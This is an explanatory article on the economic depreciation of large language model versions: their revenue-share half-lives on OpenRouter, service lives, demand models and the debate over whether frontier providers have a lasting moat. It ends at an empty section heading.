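# Do only frontier AI models keep their value? How fast models depreciate and whether a capability lead protects providers

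## What does it mean to say that only frontier models keep their value?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code, and increasingly carries out whole tasks, by predicting one small piece of text after another. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. To train a model, a provider runs a huge amount of text and practice problems through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's weights, billions of numbers, until the output is good enough to sell. The provider then fixes the weights and sells access to them as a model version with its own release date, name and price. GPT-5.5, for example, is a model version, while ChatGPT is a product that has run on many versions.

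Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, costs a provider hundreds of millions of dollars before the model has any customers, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Korinek and Vipra (2024) estimate that training costs for the most advanced models grow by a factor of 3.1 a year, and they think such fixed costs are a large part of why so few companies compete. Running the finished model, called inference, costs something for every request, mostly for chips and electricity. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after that direct cost of serving customers. It doesn't account for spending on research, training and sales, so a provider can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

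Software companies that build on a model usually pay by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens sent to GPT-5.5 and $30 per million tokens the model generated, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Consumers and office workers more often pay a subscription. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive described subscriptions as "entitlements to some consumption rights", which customers like because they can budget for them.

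Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough chips can then download such an open-weight model, run it and sell access to it, so the developer loses control over the price. (People often call these models open source, which is not quite right. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.)

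### Where the claim comes from

The public argument about whether AI providers can protect their profits began with a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated it internally in early April 2023 under the title "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). A moat, a term that the investor Warren Buffett made popular, is a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from rivals. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

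Sernau's reasoning started from another leak, in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online. Within weeks, hobbyists and university groups were improving it. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. An add-on cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes, and people could combine several. Updating a giant model, by contrast, meant retraining it from scratch, which discarded every improvement made on top of the old one. Sernau concluded that outsiders would improve small models faster than Google could retrain large ones, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model once free ones "are comparable in quality".

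The argument depends on that last condition, and the evidence for it was thin. Sernau cited a test in which people preferred a free model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half of the time. He called the evaluation method for another free model, Vicuna, suspect. SemiAnalysis printed the memo with a note that it disagreed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later accepted that the memo was real but rejected its conclusions, in an interview with The Verge that TechYes reproduces. Three years later, Mozilla still measured a lag of about four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, so free models have kept coming close, but customers have always been able to pay for something better.

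The line about depreciation came six months after the leak. On 4 November 2023, Gavin Baker (2023), an investor who runs Atreides Management, posted on Twitter that certain foundation models (an older term for large, general-purpose models) were "likely the fastest depreciating assets in human history". Some retellings credit Baker, and others credit Eric Vishria, a venture capitalist. Baker put Vishria's handle directly after the sentence, apparently to credit him for the phrase, and the same line opens the summary of 20VC's *Eric Vishria* (2024), a podcast interview from September 2024.

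In the full text, kept by the reading service Readwise, Baker's sentence applies only to models "without significant RLHF *and* access to high quality proprietary datasets". In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers and the provider trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Baker expected four model families to have enduring value because of the data or feedback available to them. ChatGPT had Microsoft's business data, Gemini had YouTube transcripts and Gmail, Grok had the live feed of X, and Llama could collect feedback through Meta's apps. Baker added that even these four would need a new version every 12 to 18 months because they were "also depreciating".

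The list did poorly as a forecast of winners. Baker rated Anthropic a "Crown Prince" at best, but Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company took roughly half of all spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many providers' models through one connection. Meta has abandoned Llama. More importantly, Baker's condition concerned data and feedback, not a model's rank in capability.

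People repeating the line soon dropped its condition. In June 2024, 20VC titled a podcast episode with the investor Michael Eisenberg *Foundation Models are the Fastest Depreciating Asset in History* (2024), applying the line to all foundation models. In early 2025 the podcaster Jason Calacanis credited Baker with the idea and concluded that models are "not worth anything", according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks forecasts made on his show. Newcomer's *The Fastest Depreciating Asset in History, Is Also the Most Valuable?* (2026) used the phrase too, but in it the investor Jeremy Levine argued that companies such as Anthropic could still become some of the most valuable in the world.

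Baker's own view also changed. By mid-2026, in The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, he described it as a surprising fact that an overwhelming share of the economic returns to models had gone to those at the frontier. He left open whether that would continue. The popular claim of 2026 combines this later observation with the 2023 slogan but drops the slogan's original condition.

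### Four claims in one

Put together like that, the claim contains at least four statements, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. Old versions lose value fast.
2. Only frontier models earn a good margin.
3. A provider that leads keeps leading.
4. Leading pays for itself.

Old model versions undergo economic depreciation, the fall in what an asset can earn as it ages. A lorry depreciates partly because it wears out, but a model trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at release, so its whole decline in value comes from better alternatives. Zhang and colleagues find that this decline is very fast, with a frontier version's share of all spending on paid models on OpenRouter halving within about twelve weeks.

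The statement about margins compares different models on the same day. An August 2026 article in Fortune makes a typical version of this claim, saying that premium models get high prices, cheap open-weight models get the volume, and closed models without a clear edge in capability have no place left. Its main evidence is that Anthropic had about 12 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and about half of the revenue. Working out margins from these figures would also require knowing what the tokens cost to produce. A frontier model's margin also depends on how many competitors are at the frontier. When cheaper rivals appeared in July 2026, Baker, quoted in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, said that a world of two or three dominant labs with inference margins of 90 percent would be "awesome" for those labs, and that more competition would lower such margins.

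The most common mistake is to judge whether a provider keeps its lead by how fast its versions lose value. Two hypothetical markets show why this doesn't work. In a leapfrog market, providers A and B each release a version every six months, three months apart. Every release beats everything before it, and customers always buy the best version. Each version therefore earns money for three months and nothing afterwards, and neither provider ever leads for longer than three months. In a one-leader market, only A can build good models, and it releases one every three months. Each version again earns money for three months and nothing afterwards, but A leads all the time. Versions lose their value equally fast in both markets, so their lifetimes alone can't show whether a provider keeps its lead.

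Costs bring in the last of the four statements. Suppose the best version earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers, so that every version in either market brings in $3 billion before the next one arrives. If a version costs $2 billion to train, the providers make money. If it costs $4 billion, A loses a billion on every release, even in the market where A leads without interruption. (With no rival behind it, A could simply release less often. In the leapfrog market it has no such choice.)

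The real market has some of both. OpenAI displaced its own product in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 Luna eleven weeks after its flagship GPT-5.5 and at a fifth of the price. Luna scored lower on 14 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, but *From BERT to Frontier Agents* counts seven wins out of ten for Luna on professional work and multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. Companies also leapfrog one another. In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent frontier models that overtake one another every few weeks.

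A provider carries its data, methods and researchers' knowledge over from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited capability loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a frontier version. If that is right, an early lead helps with the next model, but this advantage fades over a few years unless the provider keeps investing.

### Commodity, race or customer relationship

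That versions age quickly is common ground. The quarrel is about who ends up with the profit, and there are three main answers.

Evans expects models to become commodities, goods that buyers treat as interchangeable whoever supplies them. At a London conference in May 2025, he argued that anyone with enough money could build a model to rival the leaders' (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). He saw no network effect, which makes a product such as Windows or Instagram more useful to each user as others join, so that a large market share reinforces itself. In July 2026 he asked whether models would have lasting pricing power or become low-margin infrastructure, and answered that "every dynamic we can see points to the latter". Evans's *Ways to think about token pricing* compares models with mobile data, where traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude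 in twenty years and annual revenue has reached a trillion dollars, but the companies that built services on top captured the value.

Evans hedges his forecast that models will become a commodity. He grants that analogies predict nothing, and he lists what would prove him wrong, such as a shrinking field of competitors or models pulling clearly ahead in different kinds of work. He also says that the gross margin on inference is 40 to 50 percent by most reports, which is high for a commodity business. But he made the forecast during a shortage of computing capacity, which can keep prices up, so high margins in 2026 do not refute him, though they would begin to if they outlasted the shortage.

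In *The moat is moot*, an essay of 3 December, Nicolas (2026) accepts almost all of the argument about individual models, including that the quality-adjusted price (the price of a fixed level of capability, whichever model supplies it) falls about tenfold a year. But Nicolas denies that the same follows for the companies, for which the question is "who stays ahead", and cites prices on OpenRouter as evidence. In January 2026 a million tokens cost $1.21 on average from closed models and $0.28 from open-weight ones. By October the prices had fallen to $0.52 and $0.084, but closed models had gone from 4.3 times the open-weight price to 6.2 times. Nicolas attributes the higher ratio to timing. Open-weight models take three or four months to match a closed one, a delay known as the capability lag, while Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model every eight weeks at the median, so they are already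 selling newer models when the open-weight ones catch up. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, takes a similar view. In a May 2026 interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, he called the returns to frontier intelligence "extremely high".

The OpenRouter prices are good evidence that buyers pay more for closed models as a group. They are weaker evidence that any one company has a lasting lead, because Nicolas himself describes two leading companies, and customers who can switch between them have some power over the price. The averages also combine large and small models, new and old, so a change in what developers buy would shift the ratio even if no provider changed a price.

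Nadella made the case for products and customers in the same interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in late 2025. He argued that a company that builds the best model may suffer a "winner's curse" because its achievement is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. Whoever has the data and the scaffolding, meaning the software that gives a model tools and documents and corrects its mistakes, can take a capable open-weight model, train it further and keep the customer. In *Old Moats for New Models*, the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask more generally whether a company can control the knowledge its innovation creates, and whether a newcomer needs complementary assets, meaning specialised infrastructure and capabilities that established companies can ration access to. Switching costs, meaning the money, work or risk involved in moving to another provider's model, are also part of this case.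 Baker's 2023 post, which stresses private data and feedback from large numbers of users, is closer to this position than to the claim about the frontier that grew out of the post.

Microsoft sells the products and infrastructure that Nadella expects to hold the value. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, one of his interviewers, challenged him by pointing out that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from well below 40 percent to above 60 percent during 2025, even though there was more open-weight competition than ever. Nadella replied that a company building a tool on an expensive model will eventually replace that model. He allowed that "the argument can be made both ways", and said he would be wrong if a single model got so far ahead of all the others that it took the whole market.

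## How fast does a model lose value after release?

Providers rarely publish what a single model version earns, so the best measurement comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes how many tokens each model handles there. Zhang and colleagues used these figures to build a weekly revenue history. They gathered 437 old copies of OpenRouter's rankings from the Internet Archive and took the most recent 22 weeks from OpenRouter's data service. The history runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and covers 358 model versions from 41 developers.

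OpenRouter charges each provider's list price plus a small fee, so a version's weekly revenue is its input price times the tokens customers sent, plus its output price times the tokens it generated. For example, GPT-5.5 is priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. In a hypothetical week with 100 billion tokens in and 10 billion out, it would earn $500,000 plus $300,000, or $800,000. If all paid versions together earned $8 million that week, its revenue share would be 10 percent. Free versions are excluded because they earn nothing.

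A version belongs to the frontier group if, in its first week on sale, it ranks in the top tenth of available versions for capability. The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. A version stays in the group permanently, even after newer ones pass it, which makes it possible to follow what happens to it. The main result uses 62 frontier versions with at least 26 weeks of data each.

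The clock starts when a version is four weeks old, because customers need a few weeks to build it into their software. From then on, the median frontier version loses half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year it has about 4 percent left, although other ways of measuring the yearly loss put it anywhere from 91 to 97 percent. Drawing the frontier at the top twentieth or the top fifth barely changes the half-life, the time in which the share halves, which stays between 10 and 12 weeks. (If they had started from each version's best week, the half-life would have been only four weeks. But a best week is partly luck, and sales usually look worse after a lucky week.)

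On this evidence, frontier versions do not keep their value better than others, in the sense of holding their share for longer. The half-life is 13 weeks across all 176 versions with enough data, including frontier ones. A frontier release may well earn far more at the start, since the ten largest versions take 88 percent of paid revenue in a typical week, but it then declines at least as fast as the rest. The rate of decline differs widely between uses. In translation, for instance, frontier versions lose no share in their first year.

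*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler count from the same marketplace that is consistent with this pattern. The ten leading models of December 2025 had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

### A falling share of a growing market

A version can lose nearly all of its revenue share and still earn about as much as before if the market grows fast enough. Zhang and colleagues tracked 28 frontier versions that were still on sale 52 weeks after launch. The median version had lost 91 percent of its revenue share since its fourth week, but its revenue in dollars was down only 8 percent because paid revenue on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold over the same weeks.

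Market share is the right measure of depreciation, which is the gap between what an old asset and a new one earn at the same time. Market growth raises the earnings of both. If freight rates double in a year, for example, an old lorry may earn as much as it did the year before, but a new lorry earns much more. A provider that wants to know whether a version will repay its training cost needs its revenue in dollars instead, which depends heavily on the market the version sells into.

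Calculations based on OpenRouter's own growth probably understate how much revenue a version loses, because OpenRouter's paid revenue has grown much faster than that of the largest providers. OpenAI's total revenue was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times. At those growth rates, Zhang and colleagues calculate, the median surviving version would have lost 67 to 78 percent of its revenue in dollars.

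| Growth of the market over the next 48 weeks | Weekly revenue at the end |
|---|---|
| None | $7 to $9 |
| Threefold, like OpenAI's revenue | $22 |
| Four and a half times, like Anthropic's revenue | $33 |
| About twelvefold, like OpenRouter | $92 |

(The first row is a range because the figures are medians. The version with the median loss of share is not the version with the median loss of dollars, so the two don't multiply out exactly.)

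Even these amounts are too high for frontier versions in general, because the table leaves out versions that providers withdrew before month twelve, which earn nothing by then. The 8 percent figure also depends heavily on how the frontier is defined. When Zhang and colleagues redefined it as the top tenth of each week's new releases, the median loss in dollars on OpenRouter rose from 8 to 39 percent, while the loss of share rose only from 91 to 96 percent. The evidence that a year-old version has lost nearly all of its share on OpenRouter is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its income has held up.

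Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, accounted for 83 percent of all paid revenue on OpenRouter in February 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February, and within four weeks the older model's share had fallen by three quarters, to about 21 percent. Anthropic had not changed the older model's price since its release.

Converting those shares into dollars requires OpenRouter's total revenue. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used daily figures from the platform in the same months to estimate this at about $85,000 a day in January 2025 and more than $200,000 in April. Daily revenue varied widely, but if the overall growth was steady, the total was about $130,000 a day when the successor arrived and $170,000 four weeks later. On that assumption, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revenue fell from about $108,000 a day to about $35,000, a drop of two thirds,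 while its share fell by three quarters.

The two measures nearly agree here because the market had only four weeks to grow. If OpenRouter had grown twelvefold in that time, the same loss of share would have left Claude 3.5 Sonnet earning about three times as much as before. Growth on that scale takes about a year, so the dollar figures can hide a slow loss of share but not a sudden one.

The 12-week half-life summarizes many versions well, but it would have been a poor forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful one. Eight months after release, when the median frontier version has lost more than three quarters of its share, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still dominated the marketplace. It then fell much faster than the median. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, followed a more common course, climbing to 18 percent of paid revenue and then declining in steps to less than 1 percent a year after launch.

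Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped as use of 3.7 rose, while DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Most of the lost business seems to have gone to Anthropic's own new version. (Across all frontier versions, as the next section explains, rivals take most of it.)

### Retirement dates and other assets

Providers keep old versions on sale long after they have earned most of their revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish shutdown dates for each model. Across 141 such models, Zhang and colleagues find a median service life of 16 months, ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Providers give final notice of retirement a median of 11 months after release. By then, a version has 2.5 percent of its peak share and has earned 88 percent of the revenue it will ever earn on OpenRouter. The typical retired version stayed on sale for eight months after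 its share fell below a tenth of its peak.

The long tail is a problem for depreciation estimates based on service lives. National statisticians usually rely on these estimates because they can seldom observe what an asset earns at each age. They work out how long the asset stays in use and spread its loss of value over that time. For a model that stays in service for 16 months, the standard method leaves 29 percent of its value after the first year, compared with 4 percent based on its revenue share.

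Zhang and colleagues compare their rate with those that companies and governments use for other assets. The software and research rates below come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the server rates come from the accounts of large technology companies, which spread a server's cost over five to six years.

| Asset | Value left after one year |
|---|---|
| Frontier model version, by revenue share | 4% |
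| Model version, by its 16-month service life | 29% |
| Packaged software | 45% |
| Custom and in-house software | 67% |
| Servers | 72 to 76% |
| Business research and development | 78 to 84% |

On these figures, a model version loses value about ten times as fast as the servers it runs on. The comparison uses continuous rates because a yearly percentage loss can't exceed 100. A provider that wrote off the cost of a version over the life of its servers would therefore still be reporting the expense years after most of the income had arrived.

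Part of the gap comes from the difference in methods, though. The official software rates are based on service lives, which also make models look far more durable than they are. If someone tracked one release of an office program by its share of new sales, that share would probably collapse too when the next release came out. Using the same method for both is fairer. By service life, a model version loses 71 percent of its value in its first year, against 33 to 55 percent for software. Models still lose value faster, but the difference is much smaller than in the top row of the table.

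The server depreciation rates also depend on judgment, because companies choose the useful lives they use in their accounts. Investors have argued publicly about whether those lives are too long. Amazon shortened the life of part of its server fleet in 2025 and gave the pace of progress in AI as a reason. If servers lose value faster than the accounts show, that also narrows the gap between their depreciation rates and those of models.

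### Customers who switch more slowly

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing one line of text. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, as well as ChatGPT and the other consumer apps that providers run themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their rates as applying to revenue that rivals can contest. They expect old versions to last longer in large companies that have already tested them in their own systems.

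OpenRouter looks ordinary in one respect: its token volume has grown no faster than the volume Google reports across all its products. Its customers also move between models less than its reputation suggests. Fradkin found that four popular applications each used a mix of models, but these were not typical. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of data. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that more than half of firms relied on one model in any given month.

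Most applications replace their models over time, even if they rarely run several side by side. Zhang and colleagues checked this with archived pages for 277 applications, which list the ten models that each application used most. Within an application, a frontier version's share fell by 5 to 6 percent a week, compared with 7 percent for the same versions across the whole marketplace. The figure within applications is probably too low, because the pages omit a version once it leaves an application's top ten.

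*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that some groups of early users stay with a model far longer than users who arrive later.

The clearest evidence that a model can stay in use longer outside OpenRouter comes from Datadog, whose software monitors other companies' systems. Its *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers that run AI applications. In March 2026, 22 months after its launch, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined. About 22 percent of the organisations used it, roughly the same share as used the much newer GPT-5.4. On OpenRouter, GPT-4o had fallen below 1 percent of revenue within a year.

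The two figures measure different things. Datadog counts requests and organisations, so a company that sends a few cheap requests to an old model counts as much as one that spends heavily on a new model. OpenAI also sold several dated releases under the name GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues treat each release as a separate version, while Datadog reports them all under the one name. If both differences were removed, GPT-4o would look less durable among Datadog's customers, but it would be unlikely to look as short-lived as it does on OpenRouter.

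Company surveys suggest that the pace depends partly on the provider. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed corporate technology chiefs for *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*. It found that 75 percent of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models, in production, while only 46 percent of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version. Many of these OpenAI customers kept earlier models that they had adopted early and that "work well enough". *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites other figures, in which, within a year, 66 percent of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used and 11 percent changed provider. If no team did both, about a quarter did neither.

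Old versions also stay in use among open-weight models, where no provider can force customers to move. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests sent through AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to many hosting companies, in the last three months of 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, about a year old by then, drew more requests than the newer V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was still among the busiest models, although Alibaba had released a newer generation. Li and colleagues caution that this is a snapshot. It shows that old versions are still used, but not how quickly newer ones are replacing them.

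None of these sources tracks spending week by week, so nobody can yet give a half-life for enterprise contracts. In the surveys, businesses upgrade perhaps once a year. At that pace, an old version would earn revenue for several times as long as it does on OpenRouter, but most of its customers would still leave within a year or two. The twelve-week figure is best read as applying to the part of the market that switches models fastest.

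Zhang and colleagues expect an old version's traffic to fall at least as quickly in consumer apps as on OpenRouter, because providers usually make a new model the default in those apps on the day of release. They have no data to test this, but Datadog mentions that OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT while businesses were still sending it requests from their own software. A subscriber pays the same monthly price before and after such a change, so the provider loses no revenue when it moves people to a new version. Subscription revenue depends on whether subscribers stay, and little on how quickly a single version declines.

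### Models in scientific research

Scientists are another group that changes models slowly, and their papers go back further than OpenRouter's records. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked citations of 62 models, a different 62 from those on OpenRouter, in more than 108,000 papers published between 2019 and 2025. A language model sorted the citations, and the study counted only the roughly 22,500 papers that had used a model in their method. It then measured how long each model took to reach its peak yearly use, and the model's lifespan, defined as how long its yearly use stayed above half of that peak.

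Newer models reach their peak sooner and have shorter lifespans. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after about 18 months. With each later year of release, the time to the peak shortens by 27 percent and the lifespan by 23 percent. The year of release predicts a model's lifespan better than its size, its design or whether its weights are open.

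This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from a marketplace and nearly all of the models are free to download, so price can't explain why scientists stop using them. The lifespans aren't comparable with OpenRouter's, because papers appear months or years after the experiments they describe, which makes every model look longer-lived than it was in the laboratory. The data may also overstate the trend toward earlier peaks, since a model released in 2023 has had only three years to peak and a later peak would not show up yet. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising and also repeated the analysis with only those that had at least four years of data. In that repeat analysis, the time to peak shortened by 18 percent a year instead of 27. Newer models do seem to be peaking sooner, but the size of the change is uncertain.

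Scientific use of a model takes 18 months to peak, but a typical commercial version stays in service for only 16, so a closed model can disappear while scientists are still adopting it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language research. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent on at least one that was no longer available by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every closed model used, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

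## Why do old models lose customers when nothing about them has changed?

A provider fixes a version's weights at release and seldom changes its price afterwards. On OpenRouter, closed models change price in fewer than one in twenty months, but the alternatives to them change almost every week. For four well-known versions, Zhang and colleagues counted other companies' releases that were roughly as capable or better, and newer versions from the same company.

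| Version | Comparable releases by rivals | Releases by its own developer | Changes to its own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 10 | 5 |

A leading version therefore faced a serious new rival more than once every two weeks. It declined partly because buyers compare models, and a better release makes every existing model less attractive.

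### How a rival's release lowers a version's share

Economists often describe this kind of choice with a logit demand model, which gives each version an appeal based on its capability, price and features such as speed. Buyers have different needs, so they don't all pick the same version. A version's market share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer.

Suppose four versions each have an appeal of 1, so each has 25 percent of the market. A fifth arrives with an appeal of 3. Total appeal rises from 4 to 7, the new version takes 43 percent, and the other four drop to 14 percent each. All four have lost the same proportion of their share, even though their appeal is still 1.

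Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model to the weekly shares of 261 versions. They measured capability in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely paid models differ from one another. The best available model improves by about one unit a year. θ (theta) measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. If θ were zero, buyers would ignore capability, and if it were enormous, they would all buy the best model. They estimate θ at 2.74, which means that a version one unit more capable than another, at the same price and otherwise alike, has about fifteen times the appeal.

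The model leads to a simple rule for how fast an unchanged version declines. Let *s* be the version's market share and *g* the yearly improvement in the alternatives, which comes from new releases. The appeal of the alternatives then grows at a rate of θ*g*. They make up 1 − *s* of the market, so total appeal grows at θ(1 − *s*)*g*. The version's own appeal stays where it was, and its share must shrink at the same rate:

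**rate of decline = θ(1 − *s*)*g***

A frontier version on OpenRouter averages a 1.6 percent share in its first year, so *s* is 0.016, and *g* is 1.03 units a year. The rule gives a fall of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year. Log points measure proportional change, and successive falls can be added together. A fall of 1 log point leaves 37 percent of the starting value, and a fall of 2.78 leaves 6 percent, so the model predicts that a typical frontier version loses about 94 percent of its share in a year.

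This prediction can be checked, because θ doesn't come from watching versions age. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by comparing versions on sale in the same week, mostly within one developer's range, to see how much more use the more capable ones got. Separately, they added up the share that 28 frontier versions lost to all other models in their first year, without using θ or *g*. The total was 2.56 log points, so the rule came within about 8 percent. (Even that gap is mostly a matter of dates. The measurement runs from week 4 to week 52, and over 48 weeks the rule gives 2.57.)

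The rule gets the size of the decline about right, but such close agreement is partly luck. Given its margin of error, θ could plausibly be between 2.0 and 3.5, which would put the predicted loss between 87 and 97 percent. The comparison also includes only the 28 versions still on sale after a year. Across all 54 frontier versions, including those that disappeared sooner, share fell by 3.4 log points a year, faster than the rule predicts.

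Customers take weeks to switch after something better appears, whereas the simple model also has them switching immediately. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 12 percent of the remaining adjustment happens each week, so half of it takes five and a half weeks. By then more rivals have arrived, so an old version is always losing share to several newer releases at once.

### Who takes the lost share

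A version can lose share because the alternatives improved or because it became less attractive itself, for instance by running more slowly. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues needed a reference point whose appeal stays constant. They used an anchor group of versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed that week.

Suppose the anchor group's share falls by 5 percent in a week. If the group's appeal is constant, the whole fall comes from growth in the appeal of other models. Another version whose share also falls by 5 percent has then lost all of it to competition. If that version's share falls by 8 percent instead, roughly 3 points of the fall come from a decline in its own appeal. For each week, the researchers then split the competitive loss among the models that gained.

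The plain logit model assumes that a new model reduces every existing version's share by the same proportion. That may be wrong when a provider releases a successor to its own model. A company that has built its software around Claude may find it easier to move to the next Claude than to Gemini. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a nested logit model, which treats versions from the same developer as closer substitutes for each other.

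| Source of the first-year loss of share | Plain logit | Nested by developer |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions from rivals | 84% | 79% |
| Newer versions from the same developer | 14% | 36% |
| Free models and others without capability scores | 6% | 5% |
| Older versions | 2% | 6% |
| The version's own price and appeal | −4% | −25% |
| Weeks without data | −2% | −2% |

(A negative figure means that something offset part of the loss. Rounding keeps the second column from adding up to exactly 100.)

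Rivals' newer versions take about four fifths of the lost share in both models, while a developer's own successors take between a tenth and a third. The estimate for successors is much less certain. Within the margin of error for how closely a developer's versions substitute for one another, successors could take anywhere from 15 to 62 percent, though rivals would still take at least 70 percent.

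Models may also compete more closely within other groups. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, divided models into open-weight and closed ones. When the price of one product changed, demand shifted about fifteen times as strongly towards products in the same group as towards products in the other. Lisk had to combine individual models into 20 broader products because the price of a single model hardly ever changes, and some of the price changes he used actually reflected changes in which models people bought. Still, if he is right, an old closed model loses more customers to a new closed model, and fewer to a new open-weight one, than the plain logit implies. This affects which rivals take the customers. It matters less for how the losses divide between rivals and the developer's own newer models, because a developer's old and new versions usually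 belong to the same group as its main competitors.

The choice of anchor matters more. With any minimum anchor age from 12 to 45 weeks, rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the loss. With a minimum of 52 weeks, their share drops to 53 percent, and the share from the version's own loss of appeal rises to 48 percent. Zhang and colleagues reasonably discount the 52-week result because no anchor that old exists in the first year of their data, so the calculation rests on an unusual selection of later weeks.

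A deeper problem with the anchor is that it assumes part of the answer. If all old versions gradually became less attractive on their own, the anchor group would too, and the calculation would wrongly attribute their decline to competitors. Old versions do sometimes lose hosting companies, slow down or get a retirement date. When Zhang and colleagues removed such versions from the anchor group, rivals still accounted for 81 percent of the loss, and the version's own loss of appeal rose to 16 percent. This check covers only the causes they could measure, so a general preference for whatever is newest, regardless of quality, would still be counted as competition.

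### Successors and new business

Case studies of single releases seem to contradict the finding about rivals. As the previous section described, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its business mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days before and after several launches on OpenRouter and found that Claude 4 Sonnet later did much the same to 3.7. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where nearly all the widely used models came from OpenAI, GPT-4o's arrival immediately reduced the share of firms using the two most popular existing models.

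This is partly because a provider launches a successor only occasionally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced nine newer versions from Anthropic and 68 comparable ones from rivals. One successor can cause a sudden drop that is easy to see on a chart, while dozens of rivals each draw away a few customers over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sudden drop was also unusual.

The other part of the explanation is that Demirer and colleagues counted tokens, whereas the calculation above uses shares. When xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it gained a huge share within a week, helped by subsidised prices and by being free in a popular coding application. Use of the other leading models continued as before, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok brought new business to the market. But every other model's share fell on the day Grok arrived, even if none of their customers left.

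The typical frontier version still on sale after a year had lost most of its share on OpenRouter but little of its revenue in dollars, because OpenRouter grew so fast. Nearly all of the lost share therefore came from growth going to newer versions rather than from a net loss of existing business. The same comparison of capability and price explains both kinds of loss, since a developer starting a new project has even less reason to choose last year's model than one who already uses it.

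Price changes explain almost none of the decline in Zhang and colleagues' calculation. Buyers could still care about price, because a new version that wins customers by being cheap counts in the table as a newer rival, and existing versions rarely change their prices. When one does, the effect can be large. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI heavily discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and use of Luna 13.8 times. Use of Sol, a related model that stayed at its list price, rose only 1.1 times. Most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other companies. Old versions therefore lose customers mostly to new products, because providers seldom cut the old versions' prices to keep those customers.

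### Applications replace their models

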